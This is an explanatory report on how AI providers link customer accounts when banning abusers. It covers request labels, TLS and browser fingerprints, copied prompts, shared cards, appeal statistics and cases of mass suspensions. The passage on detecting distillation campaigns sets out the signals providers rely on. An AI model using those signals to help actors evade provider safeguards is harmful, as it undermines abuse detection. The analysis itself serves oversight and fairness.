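Providers let an intermediary label each request with an end-user identifier, which stands for one of the intermediary's users. OpenAI calls this a safety identifier and recommends creating it by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns text into a code that is hard to reverse, and the same text always produces the same code. Anthropic has an optional user ID field in its API for the same purpose, and tells developers in its documentation not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in that field.

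Suppose the dental start-up labels every request it sends, using a different label for each of its 10,000 users. When the provider finds a violation, it can look for other requests with the same label, then block that label or ask the start-up to investigate. If ten users broke the rules, the provider can block those ten without affecting the other 9,990.

The label has to refer to the right level of the chain. If the start-up sends its requests through a pooled router, the router could label the whole start-up as one user, and blocking that label would cut off every dental practice that uses the software. The router could instead pass on the start-up's own labels for its receptionists, so that blocking a label cuts off only one receptionist. OpenRouter's interface accepts labels from developers, but a label helps the model provider only if the router passes it on in a usable form.

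Even an honest intermediary can use labels badly. Three receptionists who use the same login will share one label, so all three may lose access if one breaks the rules. An application that creates a new label for every visit will make one person look like many. Labels can also cause false links if the provider compares them across organizations. Many developers number their users, so user 42 of the dental software and user 42 of the contract software have the same label even though they are unrelated. The provider should treat a label as meaningful only within the organization that sent it.

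These labels are reliable only if the intermediary tells the truth. An unauthorized reseller that lies about who holds its accounts has little reason to be honest about who uses them. It could invent labels or give one customer's label to another, and the provider might then blame the wrong person. Labels are therefore most useful when they come from legitimate applications and routers, whose customers also most need protection from a broad ban.

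A provider can partly check whether an intermediary's labels are reliable. If the provider blocks a label and the same activity returns under a new one, the user may have signed up again. If this happens dozens of times, the intermediary either has poor control over its sign-ups or is helping the user. Such repeated returns would be a better reason than the first violation to act against the intermediary's whole account.

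Labels also reduce users' privacy. They let a provider collect everything that one patient asked a health application over several months, when it might otherwise see only a stream of unconnected requests. Hashing hides the patient's email address only from someone who can't guess it. A provider that has a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

An application can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each address before hashing it. The provider then can't test its own list of addresses, and two applications with different secrets give the same person different labels. But if the provider blocks someone in one application, it can't use the label to recognize them in another.

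## What do shared code, devices and payment cards show?

The dental and contract start-ups from the first example built their products on the same published sample code. If they moved to different cities, their accounts would no longer share an address but might still look alike. This is because the sample code determines the software description sent with each request, how the connection opens and sometimes how the prompt begins.

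### Client libraries and TLS fingerprints

Developers usually contact a model through a client library, a ready-made package that formats requests and reads the answers. The library adds headers, short lines of technical information, to each request. In *System data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer listed some of the headers that OpenAI's Python library sent. They gave the operating system, processor type, programming language, and the versions of Python and the library. Anthropic's Python library sends the same kinds of header, according to a copy of its source code on Supermodel Tools.

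The developer in the thread had a Mac with an ARM processor, Python 3.11.7 and version 1.12.0 of the library. Anyone who set up a similar Mac in the same few weeks could send identical headers, so even this much detail may not identify one computer. AgentScout's *NPM AI Packages Download Tracker* (2026) gives 20.9 million downloads of OpenAI's JavaScript library and 17.8 million of Anthropic's in the week to 1 May. The number of developers must be much smaller, since a build runner may download a fresh copy for every test, but a header that names an official library is still a hub.

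The way software opens an encrypted connection is a less obvious signal. The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic. Before encryption starts, the customer's software sends a message listing the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. A TLS fingerprint condenses this message into a short code. As Bocharov and Martinetti of Cloudflare explain in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, the common JA4 format records the TLS version and the number of encryption methods and extensions, then adds two hashes computed from the sorted lists. The fingerprint doesn't identify a customer, because two programs that use the same TLS library with the same settings produce the same fingerprint, wherever they run and whoever owns them.

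Anderson and McGrew (2020), in *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases*, compared fingerprints with records of which program opened each connection. The 100 most common fingerprints came from a median of 24.5 programs each. They also checked 68 fingerprints from a public list of malware and found that 59 matched harmless software, such as Internet Explorer or Python, more strongly than they matched malware. At one test site, 12 of them led to a million or more false positives in ten days. The malware used ordinary TLS libraries, so the list mostly identified those libraries.

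*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that included AI agents. The researchers sent 12 automated tools to websites they had built for the purpose and recorded 21 JA4 fingerprints. The download programs cURL and wget shared a fingerprint, and AI agents that ran on the researchers' own computers often had the same fingerprint as a browser used by a person. A classifier that used only the TLS fingerprint identified the right tool 45% of the time. Adding the internet address and browser details raised this to 99%. But even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only the tool, and two unrelated customers can use the same tool.

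Fingerprints also change for innocent reasons. Bocharov and Martinetti describe Cloudflare customers who blocked an unfamiliar fingerprint that turned out to come from a new browser release or a phone update. An AI provider could make a similar mistake when a client library changes its TLS settings. Hundreds of accounts would switch to a new fingerprint within days, as if one operator had updated them all. The provider could check how many networks the fingerprint comes from. Cloudflare already ranks fingerprints by the number of addresses that used each one in the past hour, according to its *Signals Intelligence* documentation.

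### How often people copy prompts

Unrelated customers can send the same prompt text because many developers start by copying a prompt. OpenAI's starter code describes the model as a coding assistant that "talks like a pirate", and Anthropic's example for developers who already use OpenAI's library contains the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Students in a programming course may all keep the instructor's wording in an exercise. An agent framework, a library for building programs that carry out tasks in several steps, can add pages of its own instructions to every request, so two strangers' accounts may share a thousand words that neither person wrote or read.

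Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected prompts from public Python code on GitHub, a site where developers publish software, for *Prompts in the Wild*. They found 85,209 prompts, of which 57,640 were distinct. These figures imply that about 42% of the prompts had at least one exact copy elsewhere in the collection. Most groups of copies contained only two, but one prompt appeared 580 times. It begins "Answer the question as detailed as possible from the provided context", and an investigator who saw its awkward grammar in two accounts might mistake it for one person's habit.

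The 42% includes copies that one developer made in several files, so it doesn't measure how often strangers copy each other. It also leaves out near copies, such as a prompt in which someone changed only the company name. Public code probably contains more tutorials and student projects than paying customers' private code does.

Conversation logs contain even more repetition. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and published the records as *WildChat*. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined a later, larger version and treated conversations as templated if at least 100 of them began with the same 500 characters. It found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the data. The most common, for a chatbot that talked to players of the game Blockman Go, appeared in 200,698 conversations. Another 145,547 used a template for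 turning ideas into prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

These are counts of conversations, so they don't show how many people used a template. Nine of the ten most common templates appeared in intense bursts after September 2024, which suggests that a few operators were running automated programs. The Midjourney template was the exception, perhaps because many people had found it online and pasted it in. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports large families of near-identical prompts in WildChat, such as those from bots that generate images or label data.

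Researchers who use the logs can't easily tell how many people were involved either. Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) told users apart by hashed IP address and country, so a whole campus could have counted as one user. They also removed near-duplicates from an earlier version of WildChat, which cut the number of English conversations by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336.

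The best evidence that strangers seldom share prompts comes from a large cloud provider. A provider can save the intermediate results of processing a text and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found that this reuse rarely happened between users. The researchers infer that API users tend to write their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a program sends with every request, instead of using library templates. If so, two accounts that send the same long prompt are more likely to have one owner than the GitHub figures might suggest.

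This method only counts text that matches from the beginning. If two developers copy the same template but each puts their own company name in the first line, their copies would share almost nothing in the cache, though a program that searches for similar text would match them easily. Large customers also dominate the measurement. In one of the study's sets of records, 15% of users sent 90% of the requests, so students and hobbyists, who probably copy the most, would hardly affect the result.

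As with surnames and addresses, the value of a matching prompt therefore depends on how many unrelated customers use it. Suppose 300 students use an exercise prompt, each from one account, and one actor uses the same prompt in 20 other accounts. A rule that links every pair of accounts with the same prompt creates 51,040 links, but only the 190 between the actor's own accounts, about 0.4%, are correct.

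A provider can't give less weight to common prompts as easily as it can to common addresses. If 300 accounts send the same text, it may be a popular template or one actor's private prompt that is common only because the actor has 300 accounts. Searching public code and course websites can help tell which. If the text has been on GitHub for two years, the match has an innocent explanation, although an attacker could also have copied it from there.

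### What repetition adds to Anthropic's sample prompt

Anthropic's sample prompt from February includes instructions to act as an expert data analyst and show reasoning. Assigning a role, specifying expertise and asking for reasoning are common enough that Basmov and colleagues list them separately among 42 kinds of instruction. The request for reasoning has some connection with distillation, because worked reasoning is useful for training another model. But a bank may also need it so that an auditor can check the analysis. Anthropic says the prompt "may seem benign on its own".

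Anthropic's suspicion rests on the volume, narrow focus and coordination of the requests, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

Volume is the weakest of these signals. If 300 accounts send 30,000 requests, each account sends 100 on average. An honest firm that writes a daily sales report for each of 100 shops would send 100 requests every day. The total looks alarming only when the provider adds the accounts together, which it has little reason to do unless they have one owner. High combined volume can show that a campaign is large once other evidence has linked its accounts, but it can't be the reason for linking them.

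Narrow focus is also normal for many businesses. An analytics firm may use a model only for data analysis, and hundreds of such firms might use the same template. But their data should differ. One firm might send hospital waiting times every Monday, and another might send shoe sales. A campaign is more likely to send a wide range of tasks that exercise one skill, with no sign of a business that needs the answers.

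The task in a request can be more revealing than the template around it. In DeepSeek's campaign, Anthropic found prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and others that had it grade answers against a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), producing scores that another model could learn from. But teachers also grade essays with rubrics, and companies use them to test their own chatbots. Requests to reconstruct reasoning seem to have fewer everyday uses, though a maths tutor might make them for a textbook that prints only the answers.

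Coordination is the best evidence that accounts have one owner. Anthropic says the synchronized traffic in DeepSeek's campaign suggested "load balancing", which means dividing work among accounts to get more done at once. Suppose 300 accounts work through a list of 30,000 questions, each question appears exactly once, and when one account stops, the others take over its share. A popular template can't explain this, because strangers who copied it wouldn't know which questions the others had asked.

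Simultaneous traffic is much weaker evidence of coordination. In a class of 300 students, everyone may run the same exercise in the same minute from the campus address, with the same library and the same prompt. These signals are dependent because they all come from the timetable. The students would also ask the same few questions 300 times, whereas the accounts in the campaign divide the questions between them.

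Even strong evidence of coordination shows only that one actor controls the accounts. That actor may be innocent, like the consultant described earlier who has an account for each client. To conclude that the actor is doing distillation, the provider would also need evidence about what the requests contain or where the answers go.

### Browsers and devices

When someone signs up or pays a bill, code on the provider's website can collect details of their browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts, software versions and number of processor cores. Together, these details form a browser fingerprint. API requests usually come from programs that don't run this code, so the fingerprint describes the computer of the person who manages the account. The provider has only headers and TLS fingerprints for the software that sends the requests.

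Early research suggested that researchers could tell most browsers apart. The first large study, by Eckersley (2010), collected 470,161 fingerprints in two weeks and found that 83.6% were unique, according to the survey *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019). Laperdrix and colleagues reported 89.4% in 2016. But in 2018, Gómez-Boix and colleagues found that only 33.6% of over 2 million fingerprints from one of the 15 most visited French websites were unique. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) suggests that this contrast shows how much the results depend on how researchers collect their data.

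*Guess Who ?* (2020) uses data from the same French website and reports that 81% of fingerprints were unique. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) compares several of these studies and includes separate results for mobile devices:

| Study | Fingerprints | Unique | Unique on mobile devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley (2010) | 470,161 | 83.6% | no figure |
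| Laperdrix and colleagues (2016) | 118,934 | 89.4% | 81% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues (2018) | 2,067,942 | 33.6% | 18.5% |
| *Guess Who ?* (2020) | 4,145,408 | 81% | 42% |

The last two rows come from the same website, so a more ordinary audience can't fully explain the low figure from 2018. The later study recorded 262 attributes of each browser. Comparing more attributes makes an exact match between two browsers less likely, but it also gives each browser more ways to change. The researchers expected over 90% of attributes to stay the same between visits nearly six months apart, which would still allow about 26 of the 262 to change. A provider that required exact matches would fail to recognize many returning browsers. If it accepted close matches instead, it would link more strangers.

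Many false links are possible even when a high percentage of browsers are unique. Suppose a provider's customers use 10,000 browsers, of which 8,100 (81%) have unique fingerprints. If the other 1,900 each share a fingerprint with exactly one other browser, the provider could confuse 950 pairs of browsers. If all 1,900 share a single fingerprint because they run on identical machines in one large school system, the provider could confuse about 1.8 million pairs.

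Organizations often create large groups of identical machines on purpose. A company may buy 500 laptops of one model, install the same software on each and update them all on the same night, so fingerprinting has few differences to detect. Phones are probably less distinctive than computers because manufacturers sell millions of the same model and owners can change less about them.

Software that runs in the cloud can be even more uniform. Developers often package a program and everything it needs into an image, a template for starting any number of identical copies called containers. Customers who build on the same public image may send requests with the same operating system, Python version, client library and TLS fingerprint. These four matches have a single cause, the choice of image.

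AI agents that browse the web for people can also make unrelated customers look linked when they sign up. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser on remote computers, had a fixed screen size of 1,280 by 960 pixels and reported 13 processor cores. If two strangers asked it to open accounts for them, both sign-ups could appear to come from the same unusual computer. But ChatGPT Agent identifies itself in its headers, so a provider can recognize it and ignore the match.

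Sometimes the provider correctly recognizes a device that several people use. Forty students may log in on one laboratory computer in a week, and a family may share a laptop. Devices also pass from one person to another, as when a company gives a departing employee's laptop to a new recruit or someone sells an old phone. Wiping the device deletes cookies and other identifiers saved in the browser, but the screen and processor stay the same, and an app may have recorded an identifier that belongs to the hardware. If a banned actor sells a laptop in March and its new owner opens an account in June, a match correctly shows that both people used the same laptop, but not who is using it now. As with addresses, the provider has to know when each account used the device.

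### What a matching card shows

A card ends up on two accounts only if somebody enters it twice, whereas strangers can share an address or a software library without knowing it. Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for online businesses, make shared cards easy to find. *The Card object*, a page in the documentation for the widely used processor Stripe, describes a "fingerprint" code that identifies a particular card number. It says the code can be used, for example, to check whether two customers signed up with the same card. The AI provider can make this check without seeing the full number.

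The match is reliable, but it can miss repeat uses of a card. With Apple Pay or Google Pay, the processor may receive a substitute number instead of the one on the card, so a person who types in the card number for one account and uses a wallet for another may appear to have two cards. Stripe notes that some cards in India can also have two fingerprints, one for India and one for other countries. Each processor also makes its own fingerprints. The payments company Gr4vy tells businesses to compare its fingerprints only with others it has issued, so a provider that changes processors may be unable to match old records with new ones.

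A provider that lacks the fingerprint might compare masked card numbers instead, but these are much weaker evidence. The software company Datalex warns that two payments with the same masked number may come from different cards. If only the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number are visible, the six hidden digits have a million possible combinations. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, so only 100,000 of those combinations are valid, although the issuer may not have used them all.

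The issuer prefix, the first six or eight digits, proves even less because it identifies only the bank or company that issued the card. A six-digit prefix leaves room for a billion 16-digit numbers, and an eight-digit prefix for 10 million. Prepaid and virtual cards (card numbers that exist only online) often come in large batches with one prefix. Thousands of start-ups that get virtual cards from the same finance company can therefore share a prefix even though each has its own card. Stripe's interface keeps the prefix, fingerprint and funding type in separate fields, as the field list in tiger_stripe's *Stripe.Resources.Card* shows. A provider that records only "same payment details" could not tell from that record which of these matched.

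### Why the payer may not be the user

When two accounts actually use the same card, their owners usually have some connection with the person who pays, so a shared card is better evidence of a link than a shared campus address. But the payer doesn't necessarily decide how the accounts are used, or even know their passwords.

A father may pay for his two daughters' accounts and never see what they ask the model. Couples often share a card for household bills but keep separate logins. A company may use one card to pay for the accounts of a research team and a customer service department that have never met. If an employee leaves and keeps using an account she opened with the company card, the company may keep paying for her private projects until someone checks the bill.

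Accounts paid for with the same card can belong to customers who are strangers to each other. A web agency might open an AI account for each client, put all the bills on its own card and charge the clients later. A bookkeeper might do the same for a bakery, a plumber and a law firm. The bakery and the law firm use the same bookkeeper but may not know of each other, so treating them as one actor would create a false link.

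A stolen card can link a victim's account to the thief's. Suppose a developer pays for her account with a card, and a thief uses the same number to open 20 more accounts. If the provider bans every account on that card, the developer loses her access too. The date when each account first used the card would help distinguish her from the thief, but it wouldn't prove which account is hers, because the thief might have used the number before she signed up.

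Suppose a provider finds 30,000 cards that each pay for two accounts. For 10,000 of the cards, one person uses both accounts. For 19,900, the users are relatives, colleagues or clients of the same agency, and for the remaining 100, one of the users is a thief. If the provider treats each pair of accounts as one actor, it will be wrong about two-thirds of them, even though fewer than 1% of the cards are stolen. The errors come from assuming that the person who pays for both accounts also uses both.

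What a shared card shows also depends on the violation. If a customer refuses to pay, it makes sense to look at every account on the card, because the payer is responsible for all the bills. If one account collects training data for a competitor, the card is evidence of who paid for that account and may help identify the people behind it, but it doesn't show that the other accounts on the card took part.

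### Three accounts and 300

The number of accounts on a card changes which explanations are plausible. Three accounts could easily belong to a family. A shared surname and home address would add almost no evidence of coordination, since a family would explain those too. If one account breaks the rules, the shared card gives the provider a reason to look at the other two, and their activity is better evidence than another sign that the three people live together.

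When 300 accounts share one card, a family is no longer a believable explanation. An unauthorized reseller is one possibility, and Anthropic cited shared payment methods as part of its case against DeepSeek. But a large agency, a university department or a company that runs programming courses could also pay for 300 accounts. The provider would have to look at when the accounts were opened and how they are used. An agency's accounts might have been added one by one over four years, each in the name of a real business that uses the model for its own work. If all 300 were opened in one afternoon and each began sending a different part of the same list of questions, a single operator would be much more likely.

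A mistake also harms more customers when more accounts share a card. If the provider bans everyone on the family's card because of one person, it punishes two others. If one client of the agency runs a scam and the provider bans every account on the agency's card, 299 other businesses lose access because of a company they may never have heard of.

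## How often do AI companies ban legitimate customers?

A customer who loses access because of somebody else's scam can often appeal, and Anthropic publishes figures on how appeals against its bans end. The newest are in *Anthropic's Transparency Hub* (2026), a web page last updated on 23 July. The others come from Anthropic's editions of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Overturn rate | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
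|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 14 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 14 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 12 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 37 |

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the ban reversed. It stayed between about 3% and 4% until the end of 2025 and then more than tripled. In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose about as much, but reversals rose almost 25-fold.

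Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have made more mistakes that were easy to correct, or its reviewers may have become better at recognizing mistakes. It may also have worked through old appeals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 reversals came from the 398,000 appeals. If 100,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, about 14% of the rest had succeeded.

The distillation campaigns account for little of the increase. Even if Anthropic had banned all 24,000 accounts from its February disclosure during these six months, they would make up about 0.2% of the total.

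Anthropic may also have begun to count more kinds of ban. The two 2025 editions mention only violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with its models. The January 2026 edition adds violations of Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on which countries it serves. But Anthropic was already using this longer list when it reported 1.45 million bans, so the change doesn't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million.

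None of the editions divides the bans by cause or product, so outsiders can't count the bans that resulted from false links. The total could include a chatbot user who asked for help with a scam, an API customer who shared a card with a scammer, and someone who failed an identity check. Users with Russian passports reported bans after such checks in October, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026).

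### Why the overturn rate isn't an error rate

We can measure how often a provider bans legitimate customers by the share of its bans that are wrong or by the share of its legitimate customers that it bans, which statisticians call the false-positive rate. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were wrong, it would have banned 114,000 legitimate accounts. If it had 50 million legitimate accounts in all, that would be about 0.2% of them. Both shares could be accurate, and a company could choose to advertise the smaller one.

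The overturn rate measures neither share, because it depends on who appeals and how well the provider judges the appeals. Here are two invented sets of facts that would both produce Anthropic's published figures for the first half of 2026:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate accounts banned | 50,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Appeals from legitimate customers | 42,000 | 228,000 |
| Appeals from people who broke the rules | 356,000 | 170,000 |
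| Bans reversed, all for legitimate customers | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Overturn rate | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of bans that were wrong | 0.4% | 10% |

In the "few mistakes" column, most of the wrongly banned customers appeal, and all who appeal win. In the "many mistakes" column, only a fifth of them appeal, and the provider rejects more than 80% of those appeals. The published figures can't show which column is closer to the truth, and the true values could fall outside the range between them.

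Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in that half-year, so the figures are not direct evidence about most banned accounts. Many of the owners who didn't appeal probably had no case. Someone whose software opened 5,000 accounts, for example, is unlikely to appeal each ban when the software can open more accounts. But legitimate customers also give up. A student who had used the model twice might switch to a competitor, and an employee might assume that their employer's administrator was dealing with the problem.

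Throwaway accounts also distort the number of reversals per ban. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts in one half-year, including 1,000 that belong to legitimate customers, and 200 of those customers win their appeals. That is 20 reversals per 10,000 bans. In the next half-year, the only change is that a spammer opens 900,000 more accounts and the provider bans them all. The ratio falls to 2 per 10,000, although just as many legitimate customers have lost access.

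The 42,000 reversals don't set a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, because some may not have corrected a mistake. A provider may also reverse a ban on a customer who did break a rule, either to give them a second chance or because it believed a false explanation.

A provider can wrongly refuse appeals too, and this seems especially likely after a false link. Suppose the dental start-up from the earlier example appeals and sends proof that it makes scheduling software. That proof doesn't answer the accusation if the provider thinks the start-up and the banned contract firm have the same owner. The start-up would need to show that the two firms are separate, but it won't know to do so unless the law or the provider's own policy requires the provider to explain the ban. Without that evidence, a reviewer who sees the same shared address may repeat the mistake.

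Some commentators have read far too much into the share of appeals that succeed. A Chinese article by ASI 启示录 (2026), *离谱，Claude 半年封杀 1140 万账号！申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, cites the 10.5% rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand people wrongly than let one violator escape. The article assumes that most of the people who appealed were developers and other heavy users, but Anthropic hasn't published who they were. The opposite conclusion, that Anthropic was right in the 89% of cases where it didn't reverse the ban, also relies on an unverified assumption, that the company's second decision was correct.

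The article also collects user complaints, which nobody seems to have verified. In one, a person lost a new account after 15 minutes, before sending any messages. If this happened as described, Anthropic must have based the ban on something it knew at sign-up, such as an address, a device or a phone number. Those details could have falsely linked the person to another customer, but the ban could equally have been based on the person's location or on a correct match with an account that Anthropic had already banned.

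### Comparisons with other platforms

Anthropic's overturn rates look low next to those of social networks and online shops. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to let users challenge decisions about their posts and accounts, and to publish the results. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed directly to them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome.

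The differences between platforms show why such a comparison can't establish who makes fewer mistakes. In Maynard's figures, YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and the clothing shop SHEIN did so in 93.5%. It's hard to believe that SHEIN was wrong almost every time and YouTube almost never. Maynard suggests that marketplaces often remove a product and restore it after reviewing the decision. Most of these decisions probably concern a post or a product, whereas Anthropic's figures count whole accounts. Spammers who open accounts in bulk may also behave very differently from a shop that wants to sell a product again.

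An independent judge would be a better check than the platform itself, and the DSA lets users take disputes to an outside body. Users won 85.5% of the 7,770 such disputes that Maynard counted as decided. Platforms decided about 6,000 complaints themselves for each of these disputes, so the users who went this far may have had unusually strong cases.

Many of these wins are also weak evidence about whether the original decision was right, because users can win by default when a platform doesn't supply the material needed for an independent review. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply that material in the vast majority of cases about account suspensions.

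### What AI companies report about errors

Reports under the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) have a place for a company's own estimate of its errors. The overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains how classifiers and user reports lead to action against accounts, but it gives no error rate and leaves the figures to a separate data file. Any error rate in that file would cover only some features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, between May and December 2025, so it wouldn't measure mistakes in linking API customers.

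OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 gives no error rate for closed accounts, though it has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error". The section says that human reviewers typically judge the violations that can lead to closure, experts check the reviewers' work, and a person reviews each appeal. Its only measurement is a 42% improvement in a tool that recognizes harmful text and images.

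Those safeguards address whether a conversation broke the rules. Even if a reviewer always judged this correctly, the company could still close a second account because it wrongly thought the same person owned both. To catch that mistake, someone would also have to review the link between the accounts.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company put warnings to users in the same category as suspensions and, when it took several actions over one piece of content, counted each one. The total is therefore higher than the number of suspended customers. The letter covers ChatGPT, the video tool Sora, the company's forum and a few other services, but doesn't list the API.

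OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives worldwide counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. It has no totals for bans or appeals to compare with Anthropic's. Google's figures in Maynard's analysis cover services such as YouTube, Search and Shopping, so they don't show how Google treats customers of its AI models.

### An audit that would measure mistaken bans

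A provider could estimate what share of its bans were mistaken by taking a random sample of them and asking new reviewers to judge each account without knowing the first verdict. Customers who never appealed would be as likely to enter the sample as those who did. The sample should include bans the provider has already reversed, because leaving them out would hide known mistakes.

To hide the first verdict from reviewers, the provider would have to mix banned accounts with ones it had investigated and left alone. Otherwise, reviewers would know that every account had been banned before they opened its file. The provider would also have to remove earlier reviewers' notes and the name of any cluster.

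The reviewers would judge separately whether the account broke a rule and whether it belongs to the actor the provider linked it to. If they judged only whether the ban was justified, the provider couldn't tell false links from penalties that were too broad, and wouldn't know which to correct.

New reviewers who see only the original evidence are likely to repeat the same mistakes. They should also look for evidence that the first decision didn't use, for example by checking the company register, reading the customer's website or phoning the customer. Some cases will stay unclear. If reviewers find that 3% of bans were wrong and can't decide about another 5%, the provider should report that between 3% and 8% were wrong.

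A useful audit doesn't need an enormous sample. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share of wrong bans, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If a provider expects 5% of its bans to be wrong and wants to be accurate to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,825 cases. Suppose the reviewers find mistakes in 91 of them. The provider could then estimate that 4% to 6% of its bans were wrong, or between 456,000 and 684,000 out of 11.4 million.

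The sample would need to be almost the same size if there had been only a million bans. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every case, the review would take 1,825 hours, or about a year's work for one person, which is a small cost for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

A simple random sample could still include too few paying customers, who have the most to lose. Suppose 11 million of the banned accounts were throwaways and 400,000 belonged to paying customers. A sample of 1,825 would contain only about 64 paying customers. If 10% of those customers' bans were wrong, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, too large for the estimate to be much use. The provider should take a separate sample of paying customers. With 1,000 of them, the margin would fall to about 2 points.

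The provider should also publish the two results separately. If 0.5% of the bans on throwaway accounts and 10% of those on paying customers were wrong, the combined figure would be about 0.8%, but a business deciding whether to rely on the provider would want to know the 10% figure. For the same reason, a provider measuring false links would need a sample of accounts that it banned because of a link.

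Reviewers' mistakes matter most when wrong bans are rare. Suppose 1% of bans are wrong and the reviewers catch all of them, but they also mistakenly clear 2% of the accounts that broke the rules. They would then count about 3% of bans as wrong, three times the true share. The provider could estimate this error by adding cases with known answers to the audit, such as test accounts run by its own staff, and checking how often the reviewers judge them correctly.

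### Two companies suspended in April 2026

Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers and prepaid cards, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on the social network X on 17 April that staff had lost their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other tools, and could appeal only through a Google form, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*.

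NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces Anthropic's notice, which said that automated systems had found "a high volume of signals associated with your account" that violated its Usage Policy, and that staff had reviewed the signals to validate the finding. The notice didn't identify the signals or the rule Belo had broken.

More than 15 hours after the complaint spread, Anthropic restored the accounts. In its email, the company apologized for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal. Molina wrote that the ban was "apparently" a false positive. That was his interpretation, though the apology and quick reversal make it plausible. If he was right, a review by Anthropic's staff had failed to stop the mistake.

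The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the case as a false positive in its database of AI incidents. But the entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, is labeled as AI-generated and as not representing the OECD's official views. It presents the restored access as confirmation of a malfunction, so it adds no evidence to Molina's account.

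Anthropic has not published a cause, but several would fit the facts. Its systems may have mistaken ordinary financial work for fraud. One employee may have broken a rule, and Anthropic may have held the whole company responsible. Or Anthropic may have wrongly linked Belo to an outside actor. Only the last would be a false link, because the 60 accounts did belong to one company.

The second case is less certain, because it rests on one anonymous post. In alpinisme's *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company says that about 70 colleagues found their Claude accounts suspended on a Monday. Each received a separate email with a link to an appeal form, so the employee first assumed the ban was personal. The staff realized it covered the whole company only when they compared messages. Anthropic hadn't warned the company's administrators, and a day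 and a half later it still hadn't replied.

The author wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or satellites had triggered the ban. This is possible, since some fertilizers can be used to make explosives, but it's a guess. Nobody has published the cause of this ban either, and the post doesn't say whether the company regained its accounts.

Neither case proves a false link, and two cases can't show how common such suspensions are. We hear about the companies whose staff complain in public, and Molina's complaint reached thousands of people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic restored Belo's access on its own initiative or because of bad publicity. A company without an audience might wait longer to regain access, and its case would be less likely to reach the press.

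The cases do show that one decision can affect many people, which complicates the published counts. If Belo filed one appeal and got 60 accounts back, Anthropic could record one reversal or 60. If all 70 employees of the agricultural company filled in their own forms, a single decision produced 70 appeals. Anthropic doesn't explain on its page how it counts such cases. An audit should therefore report both the number of wrongly banned accounts and the number of customers they belonged to.

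The agricultural company also paid separately for API access. According to alpinisme, its API keys still worked after the suspension, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill, but the administrators could no longer see the company's usage or bills because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. The suspension left the company with access to the models, so it was too narrow if Anthropic thought the whole company was dangerous. It also took tools away from about 70 people, which was too broad if Anthropic was worried about only one person.

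## How have other industries and the law treated bans by association?

Other companies held customers responsible for people at the same address long before AI providers did. In the 1980s, British lenders could refuse an applicant because of the debts of someone who had once lived in the same house. A tribunal examined this practice in 1991. Airbnb, Google and Amazon have since faced similar complaints.

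### British credit files

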